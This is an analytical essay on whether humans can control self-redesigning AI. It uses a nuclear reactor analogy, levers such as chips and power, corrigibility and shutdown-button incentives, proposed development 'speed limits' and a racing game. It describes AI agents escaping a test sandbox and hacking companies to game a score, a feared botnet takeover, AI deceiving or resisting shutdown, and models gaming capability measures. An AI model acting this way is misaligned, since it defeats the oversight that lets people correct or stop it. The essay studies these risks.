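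At the first level, AI breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily than it does now, but it affects the physical world only through existing connections. People could prepare by strengthening cybersecurity, including in the automated laboratories they are now building.

At the second, AI acts in the physical world on its own, perhaps building factories and sending out space probes, but still reasons in terms people can understand.

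At the third, people can see the world changing but can't grasp what is happening, because the AI thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way. They couldn't give a useful opinion even if asked. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view on whether to have dinner before going to the park, but even after the move it will hardly understand what happened.

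Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would argue that the second level is likely and the third is not. Some people think that human intelligence is universal, so that we can understand anything given enough time. He is less sure, and imagines aliens with no feel for everyday mechanics. They might correctly predict the result of every experiment with moving objects and still never think of the wheel.

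The levels aren't exhaustive either. In the film *Contact*, aliens send plans for a device, and people build it without understanding the science. Similarly, an AI could be beyond human understanding but act in the physical world only through people who carry out its plans.

A forecast based on instrumental convergence might hold even at the third level. In an example from Arbital that Yampolskiy quotes, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. People watching a process they couldn't understand might likewise notice that it was gathering energy, and could cut off the supply if they still controlled it. But they would have to decide without knowing whether the process was about to help or harm them.

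## Limiting the process from outside

People might harness a self-redesigning process by limiting how fast it changes, what materials it gets or which changes it may make, much as a miller decides how much water reaches the wheel without controlling the river. They wouldn't have to understand how the process works internally, but they would need limits that it couldn't get around.

### The nuclear reactor

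Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and each may split another atom. If every generation of neutrons is slightly larger than the last, the reactor's output grows exponentially. Operators control the reaction without steering individual neutrons, by sliding in rods that absorb neutrons and pulling them out when they want more power.

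Craig (2006), in *Criticality and time constants*, gives a formula for the growth. After *t* seconds, the output has multiplied by

e^((*k* − 1)*t*/τ),

where *k* is the size of each generation relative to the last and τ is the average length of a generation in seconds. Most neutrons emerge almost instantly, and a generation of these prompt neutrons lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation is 0.1 percent larger than the last, the exponent after one second is 0.001/0.0001 = 10. The output has then grown about 22,000-fold, too fast for anyone to move a rod.

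Reactors can be controlled because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons emerge late, when fragments of the split atoms decay. John Denker, who says in his notes that he is not an expert, puts the delay at 13 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, this adds 0.0065 × 13 = 0.085 seconds to each generation, making it more than 800 times as long. The same 0.1 percent growth per generation then amounts to about 1.2 percent a second.

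These values roughly fit the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that each generation was 0.06 percent larger than the last and that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes. The formula gives a doubling time of 98 seconds. Fermi let the reaction grow about 16,000-fold over 28 minutes and then shut it down. An early Los Alamos paper, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, also says that the delayed neutrons make reactors easy to control.

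The delay helps only while the reaction depends on the late neutrons. If each generation were 0.7 percent larger than the last, the prompt neutrons alone would amount to 1.007 × 0.9935 = 1.00045 times the previous generation. The reaction could then grow without the late neutrons, and its output would increase more than 90-fold in a second.

AI research also has fast and slow steps. An AI can rewrite a program in hours, but a large training run takes months and a chip factory takes years. If every improvement has to pass through a slow step, that step limits the pace of the whole process. Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that self-improving AI stays governable only because such delays give human institutions time to act, and that the delays are eroding. A process would cross its equivalent of the 0.65 percent line once it could keep improving through software alone, without waiting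 for new chips or anyone's approval.

Uranium can't shorten the delay of its neutrons, but a self-redesigning process might find a quicker way to train its successors. Nobody knows the threshold beyond which AI would change too fast to control, whereas Fermi knew the equivalent threshold for his reactor and stayed less than a tenth of the way to it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits Fermi's understanding, rather than inspectors or rulebooks, with preventing a disaster. Even nuclear physicists had gaps in their understanding, however. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 released three times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert.

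The comparison may also be too pessimistic. Splitting one atom doesn't make the next one harder to split, but a program may run out of easy improvements, like the program in Yampolskiy's example that sped itself up and then stalled.

### Factories, power and people

People can slow a process by withholding something it needs, such as computing power. In a small experiment, Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did all the work after that single request, but the new model was poor, which didn't surprise him given how small it had to be. Whoever decided how much computing ordinary users get had limited the result without looking at the AI's methods.

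| What people supply | What happens if they withhold it | How the process might stop needing them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The computers stop once any backup runs out | Its own power stations, or a move to other people's computers |
| New chips | Growth slows, but existing chips keep working | More efficient programs, or its own factories |
| Labour | Repairs and building work gradually stop | Robots |
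| Permission | Changes stop, if the process obeys | Disobedience or deception |

A limit on chips restricts a process less than it seems to, because more efficient software can make up for limited hardware. Suppose people allow a process 10,000 chips, and it rewrites its program to need a tenth as much computation. It can now do what would previously have taken 100,000 chips. Conitzer suggests that a few key improvements of this kind might be enough for an AI to train a model more powerful than itself.

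A process might also take computers that nobody has given it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a process would still depend on power stations that people run, but people could hardly shut those down without losing their own electricity.

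A process that redesigned its own hardware would erode people's leverage more slowly. AI already drafts parts of chip designs, but it can't make the chips. If it designed good chips that many ordinary factories could produce, the few companies that make the most advanced ones would lose their leverage over it. If it ran its own mines, factories and power stations, people would have nothing left to withhold. Building all this would take years and be hard to hide, so losing this leverage is less likely to take people by surprise.

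People might give up control voluntarily, though. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market already depends on expectations about AI. If hospitals and power grids also came to rely on a self-redesigning process, people might not dare to switch it off, even though they still could.

### Corrigible successors

People can easily withhold permission, but this works only if the process accepts the refusal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues describe an AI that would accept it. A corrigible AI lets its makers change it or shut it down, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves its makers' ability to correct it.

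Suppose an AI with a shutdown button expects to score 10 by continuing its work. If it would score only 5 for shutting down when someone presses the button, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it would score 15, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it.

One proposed solution adjusts the scores so that the AI always expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. The AI then has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to give its successors a button. Suppose a successor with a button would score 99, and one without would score 100 because it takes slightly fewer resources to build. The AI would build the second one because it places no value on being able to shut its successor down. Soares and colleagues considered several proposals, but none had been shown to meet all their requirements.

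If only the first version is willing to accept correction, people may lose control at the first rewrite. The AI therefore has to value this willingness in its successors too. A realistic agent judges each rewrite by its present objective, so it would then protect the willingness along with the rest of that objective. Sharing Salib's worry about disloyal successors would not be enough, because an AI with only that worry would want its successors to obey it rather than its makers.

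Corrigibility is also hard to check. Engineers can confirm that a successor has a shutdown button, but not yet that it will never talk people out of pressing it. The guarantees available for time-limited tests don't help much, because a successor might cooperate throughout the test and resist a year later. Until that changes, it would be unwise to rely on a successor's willingness to be shut down without also keeping the ability to cut its power.

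### Whether a limited process still counts

Defenders of the argument from lost design might reply that they weren't describing a process that depends on people for chips and approval. Premise 1 is about a process that can rewrite everything that determines its behaviour, and this one can't.

Conitzer's working group ran into the same difficulty. Its members asked whether self-improvement still counts as recursive if humans carry out some of the steps, as they do today, or if humans only supply hardware and approve proposals. Amodei describes a spectrum from writing data-filtering code to "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

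The reply is fair if the critic's example lacks something the argument required from the start. For instance, Ellen's argument about selection has always been about machinery that needs no people, so an AI that depends on human chip factories is not a counterexample, however well people control it.

But if the defender rejects an example only because people control it, "self-redesigning process" means a process that nobody can control, and the conclusion is true by definition. We can no longer use it to judge whether an AI that rewrites its weights, training methods and chips would escape control.

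Bombs and reactors both run on chain reactions. Reactors are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can control a chain reaction, and saying that a reactor's chain reaction isn't a real one would not rescue the claim. A physicist can distinguish the two without mentioning control, by asking whether the reaction would keep growing on prompt neutrons alone. People who argue that a self-redesigning process can't be controlled need a similar criterion. They might say that control fails once the process can keep improving with the chips it has and without human approval. That claim could turn out to be false, so it is worth arguing about. If it is true, people can still try to keep AI from reaching that point.

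### Proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

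In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

The wait would set a minimum length for each generation, which would slow the process much as delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction. Suppose a model takes 120 days to build its first successor, and each later successor takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the process produces ten generations in 240 days, and the last five take about a week in total. The table shows what happens if every model must wait before it starts building its successor.

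| Wait | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 380 days |
| 60 days | 840 days |
| 90 days | 1,140 days |

The wait doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last. The restriction, as Amodei words it, also applies only to the new model, so older models could presumably continue the research during the wait.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, instead proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. These limits would restrict the size of the steps, which a waiting period doesn't, but they require a trustworthy measure of capability. Any such measure would be a proxy, and a company or its AI could learn to score low on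 it.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Two weeks isn't long to examine a new model. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

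Häggström calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping control, six of the 14-day waits would gain humanity only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei opposes stopping because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

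Other critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb the cost of the rules more easily than start-ups can. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A law enforced by an independent agency would partly answer Karpf's objection, but not Sacks's. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that Amodei's first essay had not led to any new laws.

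### Conitzer's game

The July signatories said that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Some people at the event Conitzer attended disputed the label, so he worked out when it applies.

In his game, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each start also does expected damage *r* to each player. If the damage adds up, two starts do each player 2*r* of damage. If the risk is shared, two starts are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do.

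The table gives one player's result in each case.

| Risk | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, shared | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does, so a player gains by starting if *r* is below 1. If both start, each player's result changes by 1 − 2*r*, so when *r* is above 1/2, both would be better off if neither started. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Both players gain from the race if *r* is below 1/2, and a player who starts when *r* is above 1 is worse off even if the rival holds back.

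The last row is different because the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival waits, waiting is better, since 0 is more than −1/2. If the rival starts, starting is better, because the disaster may happen anyway and joining in at least brings the benefits.

Conitzer compares this to two people who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and either could burn the house down. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well do so too, yet it would be crazy for both to light them. Conitzer thinks they might do it out of habit, if they had always used small candles safely and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

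An agreement has to do different things in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma with *r* = 3/4, a company would gain 1/4 by breaking its promise even if it were certain that its rival would keep its own, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4. In the shared-risk game, the companies only need to trust each other. If the rival starts with probability *q*, waiting gives −3*q*/2 on average and starting gives −1/2, so a company should wait if it thinks its rival's chance of starting is below one third. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every company could help provide that confidence.

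The threshold rises with the danger. If *r* were 10, waiting would be better unless the rival was more than 90 percent likely to start. But if the rival is certain to start and the risk is fully shared, a company that waits gives up the benefits without making anyone safer. Häggström's case for stopping alone is therefore stronger if the risks add up at least partly, as Conitzer thinks they probably do, or if one company's decision to stop would influence the others.

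Real companies also disagree about *r*. A company that puts it at 1/4 expects to gain 3/4 by starting, whatever its rivals do. Inspections that prove its rivals are waiting won't change its decision. A penalty larger than 3/4 would, and better evidence about the risk might.
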